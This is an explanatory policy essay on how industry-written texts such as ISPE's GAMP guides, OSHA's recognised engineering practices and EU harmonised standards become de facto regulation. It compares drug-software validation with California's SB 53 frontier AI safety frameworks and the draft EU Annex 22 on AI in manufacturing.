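# How industry-written frameworks become de facto regulation, and what that risks for AI safety

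## Rules, guidance and standards, and who writes them

A text is de facto regulation when no law requires a firm to follow it, but the firm cannot safely ignore it because regulators, courts or customers judge the firm by it. Companies and their associations write many such texts, and in drug manufacturing they have done so for decades. In artificial intelligence, the developers of the most capable models wrote the first safety policies, and legislators have since begun to base laws on them.

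A company that makes tablets on a production line run by software must by law validate that software, which means producing documented evidence that it does what its regulated use requires. The company can find detailed guidance in GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice), a set of guides from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an association of people who work in the industry. The Austrian medicines regulator, BASG, says in its *FAQ* on computer systems that GAMP is non-binding and that its inspectors do not check companies against it. BASG still recommends GAMP because industry representatives developed it in cooperation with European and American authorities. The industry's own guide has therefore helped shape the inspectors' idea of good work when they judge the company's software.

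The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any company that trains one of the most capable AI models and has revenue above $500 million a year to write a safety policy, publish it and comply with it. If the company breaks its own policy, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The legislature listed the topics the policy must address, and the company decides what to promise on each.

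The drug maker's duty comes from the state and only the method comes from industry. The AI developer writes much of the duty itself.

### The inspector and the developer

In the United States, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit drug factories to check whether they make medicines under proper control. FDA picks sites each year with a risk-based model and can also inspect when something has gone wrong. An inspector looking at software may start from the company's validation plan or report, or may follow a manufacturing process and work back to the computers behind it. After the inspection, the investigators give management a Form 483, which lists conditions that, in their judgment, may break the law. The form is not a final finding. According to FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*, the company generally has 15 business days to respond. Agency staff then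 review the form, the investigators' report and the response, and consider technical standards and scientific literature as well as the regulations. More than 90% of inspections end with an acceptable rating. A factory with an unacceptable rating may have its pending drug applications delayed or its products stopped at the border, and in the worst case a court can close it until it complies.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier developer's safety framework is its published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. It states which dangerous abilities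 the developer will test for and what the developer will do if it finds them. The California act concerns risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The act does not provide for routine inspections. Developers send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the act.

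### Six kinds of text

The documents that people in regulated industries loosely call "the rules" differ in who wrote them, who can change them and what happens to a firm that doesn't follow them.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only the legislature can amend it. For drug factories, the most important statutory provision is a clause that Congress added in 1962, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Under it, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its manufacture does not conform to "current good manufacturing practice", even if the tablets themselves are sound. The FDA can then ask a court to let officials seize the tablets or to order the company to change its practices, and it can bring criminal cases.

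A government agency issues a regulation under powers granted by statute, and the regulation binds firms as the statute does. The agency can amend it, ordinarily after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. The FDA's 1978 regulation on computers in drug factories is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*. Most of its text on computers is in one paragraph, which begins by calling for "appropriate controls". Under a companion text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs* (1978), failure to comply makes the drug adulterated. Both the drug and the person responsible are then subject to regulatory action.

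A regulator's guidance is its account of how it reads the law. The FDA's procedures for guidance are themselves a regulation, *Good guidance practices* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations. Guidance binds neither the public nor the agency, and the FDA must say so prominently in each document and avoid words like "must" except when describing a legal requirement. A firm may use another approach if it satisfies the statute and the regulations, but the firm has to show that it does. A firm that follows the guidance can expect little trouble, because FDA employees may depart from it only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". The agency decides when to revise guidance and normally invites comments on important drafts before it finishes them. Anyone, including a trade association, may also send the FDA a complete draft to consider.

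A consensus standard is a technical text that a standards body develops through a procedure open to interested parties. For US federal policy, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) also requires the procedure to be balanced, so that no single interest dominates the decisions. Participants must have due process, including time to review drafts and access to each other's objections, and a way to appeal on procedural grounds. There must also be consensus, meaning general agreement "but not necessarily unanimity". Federal agencies must use such standards instead of ones written specially for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and must report their reasons when they do not. The standards body controls revisions, though agency staff can sit on its committees and vote. A firm that departs from the standard breaks no law unless a law or regulation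 names the standard, but the firm may lose customers who insist on it.

A practice guide sets out practitioners' advice on how to meet a duty and has no legal force of its own. GAMP is the main example here, and ISPE's *What is GAMP®?* says that the guidance "does not define a prescriptive method or a standard". A consultant chairs GAMP's global steering committee, with a co-chair from the drug maker Regeneron. ISPE can revise the guide when it likes, and the federal definition's requirements for balance and appeals do not apply to it. A firm commits no offence by ignoring GAMP, but it loses a ready-made explanation of its choices. In *Good Practices for Computerised Systems in Regulated "GXP" Environments* (2007), PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, expects firms to be able to "justify and defend" their standards, protocols and records by their own risk assessments.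 A firm that does not follow a recognised guide has to develop that whole justification from scratch.

The last kind is company policy, which a firm writes for itself and can ordinarily change whenever it likes. Breaking it is normally a matter between the firm and its staff, unless a law attaches consequences to it, as California's does for safety frameworks. The FDA's 1978 regulation already took this approach by requiring manufacturers to check their automated equipment "according to a written program" that they write themselves. But the FDA also requires that the program be "designed to assure proper performance", so an inspector can object to a poor program as well as to a neglected one.

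### From self-regulation to public rules

The state's part can be larger or smaller, depending on how these texts are combined. In pure self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and does any enforcement itself. AI safety frameworks began this way. In the act's findings, the California Legislature said that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A firm can also drop a purely voluntary rule when it becomes expensive to follow.

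Public authorities can give an industry's text more influence without adopting it, as BASG does by recommending GAMP. They can also base law on a private text while keeping the power to replace parts of it. For example, US law requires a listed drug's strength and purity to be measured by the tests in the United States Pharmacopoeia, a compendium of drug standards published by a private organisation. If the government considers a test inadequate, it must first tell the body that revises the compendium, and it writes its own only if that body fails to act within a reasonable time.

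Enforced self-regulation gives the state a larger role. Each firm writes rules to suit its own operations, but a public authority must approve them and can punish the firm for breaking them. Because the firm knows its own plant or product best, its rules should fit better than a general code would. Officials can send back rules that are too weak, which stops the firm from exploiting its freedom to write them.

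Under California's AI law, the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or publishes one that omits a required topic, but no official has to approve the framework before it takes effect. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brookings calls this arrangement "co-regulation", a broad term for any sharing of regulatory work between state and industry. The narrower term is more useful here because it includes the official approval that California's law lacks. A developer under this law runs less legal risk if it promises less, and only public criticism or its own convictions give it reason to promise more.

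Direct public rules are at the far end. The state decides what firms must do and checks that they do it. For example, the FDA requires drug makers to keep a backup file of the data they enter into a computer. This rule leaves firms little to interpret, and their only part in drafting it is the right to comment.

### The gap that a goal leaves

Most rules in technical fields are less definite than the one about backup files. A rule-maker can name an act for the firm to perform or a goal for it to reach, and the FDA's 1978 regulation does both. Its examples of backups (duplicates, tapes and microfilm) have become dated, but the phrase "appropriate controls" has not. The FDA's newer rule for medical gases, under the same heading of *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also mixes the two. It requires a backup file and routine checks under a written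 program, but its one-sentence paragraph on validation names only a goal, that computerised systems that record, store or use data "shall be appropriately validated".

The vagueness is deliberate. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains that the agency made the requirements flexible so that each manufacturer could decide how best to implement the necessary controls and could adopt better technology as it arrived. Because practice must be "current", equipment that was top of the line 10 or 20 years ago may fall short today, even though the wording of the law has not changed. A phrase like "state of the art" has the same effect. A firm cannot work out its duty from the text alone and has to look at what competent firms are doing now. To that extent, the industry's habits become part of the legal test, even if nobody has written them down.

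A rule that requires only "appropriate" measures leaves open how many tests are enough, which records to keep, and whether a spreadsheet needs the same scrutiny as the system that controls a sterile filling line. The regulator can settle these questions in guidance, a court can settle them after a dispute, or a standards body or trade association can settle them in advance. Otherwise, the firm and the inspector have to settle them during the inspection, which suits neither of them.

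By BASG's account, official texts in Europe only partly close the gap. Austrian law requires validation without specifying what it involves. Annex 11, the computer section of the European manufacturing guide, describes it more concretely but, in BASG's words, "still very roughly". The 2007 guidance from PIC/S is closer to what an inspector expects, but it is also advisory, refers to GAMP at several points and includes a section on GAMP's software categories. The inspectorates know that the official texts are thin. When they proposed a revision of Annex 11, PIC/S and a working group of inspectors wanted it to clarify what authorities expect and to "remove ambiguity and inconsistencies".

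BASG says an inspectorate "cannot and must not" answer the question "How should we validate our system?", because an inspector must not act as a consultant. The inspector checks whether the company complies with the law, and the company has to learn how to comply for itself. In Britain, an industry forum began writing down how to comply, at first for the companies that supplied the software.

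## How GAMP came to describe what drug inspectors expect

The British forum was formed because of FDA inspectors. In 1983 the FDA issued them a manual, known as the Blue Book, that went well beyond the brief 1978 regulation. It called for validation reports, written procedures for in-house programming and an understanding of a program's source code. ISPE's *Computers & Data Integrity in Drug Manufacturing*, a history of the American and European rules, cites the view that the FDA paid little attention to computers until 1988. By 1991 the agency's inspectors were auditing British manufacturers and recording failures to comply.

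That year David Selby of Glaxo, Clive Tayler of Wellcome, Tony Margetts of ICI Pharmaceuticals and a few colleagues formed a group to work out and write down what regulators now wanted from computers. Wyn (2021), in *Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!*, credits Tony Trill, the UK regulator's principal inspector for computerised systems, with suggesting the name GAMP at the launch event and arguing for the guide through the 1990s.

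The European Union issued official guidance in 1992, in the first version of Annex 11. It required development records, validation reports, access controls and a log of operators' actions. But it was short and gave firms little help with how to validate a system or what to demand from the company that sold it. The forum started with suppliers, and a team led by Margetts released a *Supplier Guide* to members on 1 March 1994 and published it a year later. The team adapted general standards for software quality, chiefly ISO 9001 and a British and Swedish scheme called TickIT, to drug manufacturing, and added templates for documents such as the requirements specification. They also tied the amount of validation to the kind of software. A program that had a proven record on the market and that the buyer could not alter needed less validation than one written to order.

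The GAMP guide was addressed to suppliers, but they had little say in it at first. They could attend GAMP conferences and comment on drafts, but only drug companies could join the working meetings. In 1995 the UK regulator backed a separate Supplier Forum, where vendors, consultants and regulators discussed the guidance. The Forum and the GAMP group later merged. Wyn dates the merger to 1998, while *Celebrating 25 Years of GAMP® Americas* (Stockton, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wakeham, 2025) dates it to 2000. After the merger, drug companies and software suppliers wrote the guide together.

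Regulators helped shape later editions. The forum added material to the 1996 edition in response to comments from the European Commission and the FDA. ISPE helped fund the 1998 edition and made GAMP one of its technical committees in 2000. GAMP 4, published in December 2001, extended the guide from factories to other regulated work such as laboratories and clinical trials, and regulators were among its contributors. GAMP 5 came out in 2008, after the FDA and an international guideline had both urged firms to match their effort to the risk, and a second edition followed in 2022. ISPE's GAMP committee for the Americas, founded in 2000, has always had a seat for the FDA. According to Stockton and colleagues, the agency's Robert Tollefsen sat on the committee for many years and reviewed many of the guides.

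Regulators recommended a guide that their own colleagues had helped to shape, so their endorsement of GAMP is less independent than it looks. Those colleagues' involvement also gave companies good reason to trust the guide, since people who knew how inspectors think had read it before publication. Insiders wrote the anniversary articles, which may overstate GAMP's standing. The regulators' own documents are better evidence, but they are hard to follow without knowing the method.

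### How the method works

Testing a finished program shows that it works in the cases tested. PIC/S warns its inspectors that, for critical or complex systems, such tests give only limited assurance about hidden functions and code. Under GAMP, a firm therefore collects evidence throughout a system's life, starting before anyone writes or buys the software.

The drug maker begins with a user requirements specification, which states what the system must do and must not do. Each requirement has to be specific enough for somebody to check it. The supplier then writes a functional specification describing how the product will meet those needs, and design specifications for the people who build it. After the build, the testing goes back up through the same documents in reverse order:

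- Installation qualification checks the installed system against the design specifications.
- Operational qualification checks its functions against the functional specification.
- Performance qualification checks it against the user requirements, in the place where people will actually use it.

Engineers draw this as a V, with the specifications descending on the left and the tests rising on the right, each opposite the specification it checks. A firm can merge documents for a small project.

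The firm uses a risk assessment to decide how much of this work a system needs. It asks what would happen to the medicine, the patient or the records if a function failed, and records its reasons for calling the function critical or not. Software that controls sterilisation needs validation because a fault could hurt someone, but the canteen's booking system does not.

The firm also sorts its software into categories, because the chance of an undiscovered fault depends partly on how many other people already run the same code. GAMP 4 had five categories. For an operating system, the firm records the version and tests it indirectly by testing the application. For firmware, the software inside an instrument, the firm also calibrates the instrument where necessary and checks that it does what the user needs. A standard package requires much the same steps, and the firm considers auditing the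 supplier if the use is critical and complex. For a configurable package, the firm also records how it has set the package up, and it normally audits the supplier if the use is critical and complex. For custom software, the firm audits the supplier and validates the complete system.

The categories work less well for large integrated systems, where custom code, configured packages and firmware depend on one another. PIC/S tells inspectors that many systems span several categories and that firms must then use their own judgement, starting from the risks of the whole application.

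The drug maker is responsible even if the supplier's work is bad, but it usually cannot see inside the product, so much of the evidence has to come from the supplier. Suppliers guard their code from competitors, and PIC/S notes that a minority do not respond to requests for an audit. A drug maker can send its own auditors, share an audit with other customers, issue a questionnaire, or study the product's history of errors. It can also consider a quality certificate, though PIC/S cautions that a certificate alone is unlikely to be enough for a critical system. The 2011 version of Annex 11, which the EU shares with PIC/S, likewise states that the user should take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the supplier worked under a proper quality system.

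### A laboratory system from purchase to inspection

Suppose a drug maker buys a laboratory information management system, a program that stores test results and reports whether each batch meets its specification. The vendor sells the same program to many laboratories, and this firm enters its own tests, limits and user roles through menus. Because the firm writes no code, the system falls in the configurable category. If the firm also pays for a small program to pull readings from an old laboratory balance, that program is custom software and needs its own, fuller validation.

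The risk assessment comes out high because the firm uses the program's results to decide which batches to sell, and a wrong calculation could put weak tablets on the market. The firm puts most of its effort into the calculation, the limits and the protection of stored results, and less into details such as the position of the logo on the printed report, which could not cause that harm.

One of its requirements might be that the system shall flag any result below 95.0% or above 105.0% of the labelled strength. Another might be that the system shall record every change to a stored result, including who made it, when, and what the old value was. Both are easy to test, unlike "the system shall be reliable."

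Because the product already exists, the firm compares its requirements with what the package can do and decides how to configure the rest. It then audits the vendor to find out how the vendor tests new releases, how it tells customers about known errors, and whether it follows its own procedures when a deadline is close.

Testing starts by confirming that the laboratory has installed the right version with the right settings. A tester then checks the strength limits by entering 94.9, 95.0, 105.0 and 105.1. The system should flag 94.9 and 105.1 and pass the other two. The tester also leaves an entry blank, types a letter in place of a number, and tries to alter a result from an account without permission. Finally, the laboratory's own analysts run the system with their real instruments and written procedures. The vendor may have tested the calculation thoroughly, and the firm can rely on that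 testing if the audit supports it. But nobody else has tested this firm's limits and user roles, and PIC/S makes the drug maker responsible for the test scripts that relate to its own requirements.

By the end, the firm has a file that an inspector can follow.

| What the inspector may ask for | What it holds for this system |
|---|---|
| Inventory and validation plan | An entry for the system, its category, why it is critical, and the work planned |
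| Risk assessment | The reasons for concentrating on the calculation, the limits and stored results |
| User requirements | Numbered statements, including the 95.0% and 105.0% limits |
| Supplier audit report | How the vendor develops, tests and corrects the product, and any weaknesses found |
| Configuration record | The installed version, the limits entered and the rights of each user role |
| Test scripts and results | The steps, the expected and actual outcomes, and what the firm did about failures |
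| Acceptance report | The decision to put the system into live use, with the names of those who made it |
| Operating records | Training, access lists, backups, errors, and every change since the system went live |

An inspector is unlikely to read all of it. PIC/S advises inspectors to choose the critical systems from the firm's inventory, examine the validation evidence before the routine controls, and look out for "inconsistency, or muddled standards". It says that a lack of adequate validation evidence for an older system could be a reason to switch the system off.

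A firm that put this file together without GAMP would have to explain its own categories to an inspector who had probably trained on GAMP's.

### What regulators call it

PIC/S put its guidance for inspectors into force in 2003 and issued the current text in 2007. It describes the advice as "not mandatory for industry", and on wholesalers' systems it allows for "a best practice alternative". It endorses GAMP more strongly in some places than in others. A firm or inspector "may" consult the guide "as appropriate" on the software categories, and PIC/S notes that GAMP "adopts, but does not mandate" the V-model. Elsewhere PIC/S calls the supplier guide "essential guidance" and describes GAMP as widely used as an industry standard. The chapter on inspections tells inspectors to study a firm's evidence on the technology "through the application of GAMP etc." Although no single sentence makes GAMP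 compulsory, an inspector trained on this document learns to recognise good work in GAMP's terms.

In 2008 the inspectors who oversee clinical trials in the EU agreed to use the PIC/S text, with its wording unchanged, as their reference for computer systems, according to the European Commission's *Annex III to Guidance for the Conduct of Good Clinical Practice Inspections* (2008). Through that text, GAMP, which began with factory automation, reached the inspection of trial databases.

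The FDA and the UK regulator recommended GAMP more directly. According to ISPE's history, the FDA's 2003 guidance on electronic records referred readers to either GAMP 4 or the agency's own *General Principles of Software Validation* for more on validating computer systems. The same history says that the UK regulator recommended GAMP 5 in its 2015 guidance on data integrity, the requirement that records be complete, accurate and traceable to whoever made them. These are recommendations, not requirements, and BASG takes a similar position in Austria.

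The EU revised Annex 11, which is binding, in 2011. Mangel observed in *New EU GMP Guide Annex 11 "Computerised Systems"* that the new wording gave companies room for interpretation. For the details, Mangel referred them to GAMP 5 or the PIC/S guidance, and the PIC/S guidance also refers to GAMP.

*Computer Systems Validation (Yellow Cover)*, from the Pharmaceutical Quality Assurance Committee of Britain's NHS, treats GAMP as part of the duty to validate. Its introduction says that Annex 11 had brought in a requirement to validate computer systems, and that this validation "should comply with GAMP" requirements. PIC/S, writing about the same annex, had told industry only to consider GAMP's recommendations as appropriate. The NHS committee was writing to help hospital staff, for whom the distinction may not have mattered much, because GAMP gives a pharmacist who has to validate a system by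 a certain date an approach that an inspector is unlikely to reject.

The inspectors' documents also took material from the industry's. PIC/S reprinted GAMP 4's table of categories with ISPE's permission. Its chapter on staff and training is based largely on a guideline from APV, a German pharmaceutical association, and it refers inspectors to an appendix of GAMP 4 for a copy of that guideline. ISPE goes further in its history, concluding that the main ideas of GAMP, APV and similar bodies "eventually found their way into the regulations". ISPE has an interest in telling the story that way, but the PIC/S text supports much of it.

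### Paperwork beyond the risk

All this documentation costs money, and some of it has done little for safety. The clearest admission of this concerns a public regulation, the FDA's Part 11 rules for electronic records and signatures. The FDA issued them in 1997, after several years of talks with an industry that wanted permission to give up paper. Firms were unsure which records the rules covered. Many read them broadly, and so validated systems and installed automatic logs of every change where they saw no need for either.

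In 2003 the FDA largely agreed with them. According to ISPE, the agency accepted that broad readings of Part 11 had raised costs beyond what the rule's architects foresaw and had discouraged new technology without benefiting public health. The FDA narrowed the range of records covered and relaxed enforcement of several requirements, including validation. It left firms to decide, from a risk assessment, which systems to validate and how thoroughly. The guidance that made these changes also recommended GAMP 4, so the FDA gave firms more of the decisions and directed them to the industry's guide for help.

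The complaint persisted. Wyn argues that the traditional way of qualifying computer infrastructure, with protocols written and filled in by hand, neither ensures that it performs well nor protects it against attack. Signed test sheets record the state of a server on the day of the test, but its settings may change the following week.

The FDA's later remedy was Computer Software Assurance, guidance it published in draft in 2022 on the software that medical device makers use in production and in their quality systems. Under this approach, manufacturers start from what could go wrong and choose the lightest testing that gives enough confidence. A tester might follow a detailed script for a function that could harm a patient, but explore a low-risk function without a script and note what happened.

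It is hard to tell whether the industry or the FDA drove this correction. Stockton and colleagues point out that ISPE had put the approach into a guide on data integrity in 2020, two years before the FDA's draft, and had expanded on it in the second edition of GAMP 5. That is good evidence that the industry did not have to wait for permission. But the FDA's device centre had its own programme, Case for Quality, which encouraged firms to cut needless cost and concentrate on whether software was fit for its purpose. GAMP's members supported that programme, and an FDA official could sit on their committee for the Americas throughout. Because the same people were in touch for years, the publication dates are not enough to establish who persuaded whom.

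Drug and device makers pay for validation, so they had good reason to want less of it. But they were not confident that inspectors would accept less documentation, and only the regulator could give them that confidence. Neither of ISPE's anniversary articles quantifies the savings, so the case for the new approach still rests more on argument than on measurement.

### Artificial intelligence and the new European annexes

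By the summer of 2023, members of GAMP's working group on AI were getting many questions about whether and how AI could be validated. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025), in *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, say these questions led to a separate guide, which they describe as an industry response to recent papers from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The guide keeps GAMP's life cycle and risk assessment, and adds advice on checking whether data suit the purpose, testing models, and monitoring their performance in use. It also covers "dynamic" systems, which continue to change after they enter service.

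ISPE (2025) published the 290-page guide in July 2025. It costs members $540 and everyone else $1,125, while the PIC/S guidance is free. The price is trivial for a large drug maker, but less so for a hospital unit or a patients' group that wants to know what standard the industry has set itself. ISPE lists 13 people in the core writing team, none of whom works for a regulator. Their employers include Roche, a university, a maker of surgical robots, consultancies and software firms.

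In the same month, the EU and PIC/S released drafts of a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI for consultation. The revised Annex 11 would replace the 2011 text and grow from 5 pages to 19, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). The draft broadly follows GAMP. Firms would validate systems over their whole life, write requirements first, trace each test to a requirement, and base the amount of work on risk. They could use a supplier's documents if they reviewed them carefully and stayed fully accountable.

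The draft departs in its detailed requirements, which call for completed test scripts and, where relevant, screenshots as evidence. Firms would have to approve the scripts in advance and make them detailed enough for someone to repeat. A test would count towards validation only if it traces to a requirement. A firm could use another method only after proving and documenting that it gives at least as much control.

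ISPE (2025) objected to much of this in its October comments. It wanted the annex to state only what regulators want to see and leave the methods to industry, which already describes them in many guides. It argued that compulsory scripts would rule out automated testing and exploratory testing, in which a skilled tester looks for faults without a fixed plan. It saw no benefit in copying a supplier's requirements into the drug maker's own files, where the copy could become outdated. It also warned that methods designed for qualifying equipment and buildings would do harm if inspectors applied them to modern software.

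The point about exploratory testing is a good one. Testers have worked that way for decades, and a script written in advance can only test for problems that its author thought of. ISPE also asked the regulators to restore the current requirement for an inventory of systems, which they had left out of the draft. But ISPE publishes the best-known guide to the "how". If regulators confine themselves to the "what", firms will need that guide even more, and the regulators will have less text of their own to check it against. EFPIA, the European federation of drug makers, asked the regulators to consider aligning Annex 11 with a chapter of GAMP 5 on software tools.

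The revision of Annex 11 is running late. According to the ECA Foundation's *Revision of the EU GMP Guide Annex 11 "Computerised Systems"*, the final text was first due in summer 2026. In April 2026, an EMA official told ISPE's European conference that the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to work through them in detail (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). When PIC/S (2026) revised its manufacturing guide in September, the change it announced was an updated annex on retained samples. Inspectors still use the 2011 text until the new Annex 11 is published.

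Annex 22 departs more sharply from the industry's approach. The draft covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In those critical uses, it would permit only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, large language models and models that keep learning "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The GAMP guide, by contrast, advises on running systems that change.

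Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case that shows why regulators are cautious. A drug maker used an AI tool to rate the severity of manufacturing faults, and quality staff approved every rating. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it found none of the words it relied on, such as "sterile", so it rated every fault medium or low, though some should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, so the reviewers didn't notice the problem until somebody compared several months of results by site. A validation file completed before launch would not have caught the error unless it had tied the tool to the site where the model was trained. The drug maker now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool anywhere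 new.

The draft addresses this partly by requiring checks on the human reviewer. If a firm tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it has to monitor how consistently that person performs, as it would for any manual job. The model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm has to measure how well its people did the work beforehand. These conditions are demanding, and the industry has put less effort into contesting them than the ban.

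Regulators received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22. At a meeting with EMA in February 2026, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI in critical uses under robust risk controls. According to notes published by EMA (2026), the regulators replied that they were in "listening mode" and had no position yet. EMA then held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed one EFPIA speaker for the industry's opening remarks and another for the first topic, how to regulate adaptive and probabilistic models. On the second day the drafting group met in private to review what it had heard. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the agency was reassessing the exclusion.

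Publication of the final text has also been delayed. In February EMA expected to publish it by the end of 2026, but by June EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave the date as early 2027. The annex was still a draft in early November. For now, a European drug maker that wants detailed advice on using AI in its factory has an official draft that may change and a finished guide from the industry.

Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that even if the industry gets the ban removed, the draft's other requirements would still make generative AI hard to use. For example, a firm has to prove that the cases it uses to test a model are independent of the model's training data. With a large language model, the firm does not know what the training data were.

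## When a voluntary text becomes binding in practice

No law requires a drug maker to use GAMP, but a firm that develops its own method has to persuade an inspector that the method is good enough. Firms in many other industries are in the same position with other voluntary texts. Whether such a text is de facto regulation or only popular advice depends on what a firm would lose by departing from it and who would have to prove that the alternative is as good.

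A text is de facto regulation for a firm if the law allows the firm to use another method, but using an equally safe and cheaper one would still leave the firm worse off because of how regulators, courts or customers would respond. This definition excludes guides that firms follow only because they contain the best available method, and standards that the law requires everyone to follow.

Suppose the method in an industry guide costs $100,000, and a firm's engineers know another that is just as safe and costs $60,000. The firm would have to spend $30,000 on a study comparing the two before an inspector would consider the cheaper one. Even then, the firm expects a 5% chance that the inspector will reject it, which would delay a product and cost $500,000. That risk adds an expected cost of $25,000, bringing the total for the cheaper method to $115,000, so the firm follows the guide. If the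 inspector had to show that the firm's method was worse, the firm could skip the study and would use its own method, at an expected total of $85,000 at most.

The same guide can be de facto regulation for a small firm but only advice for a large one that can spread the cost of the study across its plants. For a company with 20 similar plants, the study comes to $1,500 a plant, which lowers the total cost to $86,500 per plant.

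### Good engineering practice in chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), a phrase that participants in the rulemaking had suggested. The employer chooses which practices to follow. OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), a memo to its regional offices, explains how inspectors should judge that choice.

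An employer can choose a widely adopted code, a consensus standard, a trade association's pamphlet, a manufacturer's recommendations or a document of its own. OSHA does not rank these. For example, it accepts either an American Petroleum Institute document or an international standard for installing relief valves, although their requirements differ. But OSHA will generally accept a widely adopted published text if it fits the equipment, whereas an inspector has to assess whether a company's own document represents good practice.

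The burden of proof then depends on whether a provision uses "shall" or "should". If an employer departs from a provision that uses "shall", OSHA presumes a violation, and the employer has to explain why its approach is still good practice. There is no such presumption for "should", and the inspector has to evaluate what the employer did instead.

This gives whoever drafts the industry's text some influence over federal enforcement. When a committee of engineers changes "should" to "shall", the burden of explanation moves from the inspector to any employer that adopts the new edition and does something else. Changing "shall" to "should" relieves employers of that burden. As a check, OSHA tells inspectors to notify its national office when a text appears to have become less protective. The agency says it has sometimes decided that provisions in published guidance no longer reflected good practice.

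Employers can also write stricter rules for themselves, but OSHA may then cite them for breaking those rules even when they meet the published text. This gives them a reason to promise little, and California's AI law gives AI developers a similar one. Chemical companies have less room to weaken their rules, because those rules must still amount to good engineering practice.

OSHA's memo is also guidance that names a private text. OSHA says its interpretations cannot create new obligations for employers, but the memo lists the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' process piping code as an example of a consensus document widely used in the industry. An engineer who picks that code knows in advance that OSHA recognizes it, but would have no such assurance with an obscure foreign code. The FDA gave GAMP 4 the same kind of advantage by referring drug makers to it.

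Inspectors can cite a text that neither the rule nor the employer has named. When an employer has not specified its practices, OSHA tells the inspector to find an applicable text and refer to it in the citation after the words "such as". The employer then has to answer a charge framed in that text's terms. The choice of text depends heavily on what the inspector knows. OSHA had to warn its staff about citations that wrongly applied the petroleum institute's relief-valve documents to ammonia refrigeration.

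### Laws that name a private standard

Incorporation by reference turns a private text into law. A legislature or agency names the standard in a statute or regulation, usually without reprinting it, and firms must then follow it like any other part of the law. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 encouraged the practice and is the statutory basis for Circular A-119's preference for consensus standards, but neither document makes any particular standard compulsory.

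A privately written standard can become law indirectly, when a government adopts another private body's code that incorporates it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), a summary of a federal appeals court decision, describes an example. ASTM, a nonprofit that develops technical standards, wrote ten standards that the International Code Council, another private body, incorporated into its 2018 building code. Philadelphia and several other jurisdictions then adopted the code as law, so builders in the city have to comply with the ASTM standards too.

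ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards. The 2018 code still refers to the old versions, so a builder may have to follow a version that ASTM has replaced. The delay also has an advantage, because a private committee cannot weaken the law by revising its standard unless someone in government adopts the revision.

### The European presumption of conformity

The European Union gives standards legal effect without making them compulsory. EU product laws set general requirements, such as that a toy must be safe. The European Commission then asks one of three recognised European standards bodies to write the technical detail. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, and the standard becomes a "harmonised standard". Authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.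 The EU's AI Act uses the same approach.

A manufacturer may still choose another design, but it then loses the presumption of compliance and has to prove that its product meets the law. If a product is built to the standard, an authority that doubts it has to find the evidence against it. This shift in the burden of proof gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow the standard even when another design would be as safe.

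The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016), the EU's highest court, considered the legal status of such a text in a case about gravel. Irish Asphalt had supplied rock aggregate to James Elliott Construction, which used it in a building whose floors and ceilings later cracked. The court held that it could interpret the European standard for such aggregate, EN 13242, although a private body had written it. According to the RENFORCE Blog (2017), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Advocate General, the court's legal adviser on the case, had gone further and regarded them as acts of the EU's own institutions.

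The ruling raised the status of the standard, but according to EU Law Radar, national law alone decides whether the standard supplies an implied term in a private contract. Proof that the stone met EN 13242 would not by itself have settled whether Irish Asphalt had sold its customer what the contract required.

### Customers, insurers and courts

A customer can make a voluntary text binding by requiring it in a contract, without a regulator's agreement that it is the best one. A supplier that departs from the text is then in breach, and the customer does not have to show that the departure was unsafe. If most large buyers insist on the same standard, a supplier may have no practical alternative, even if no public authority has mentioned it. A buyer whose contract does not mention a standard may still benefit from one if national law makes it part of the contract. In the Elliott case, the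 EU court left that question to the Irish courts.

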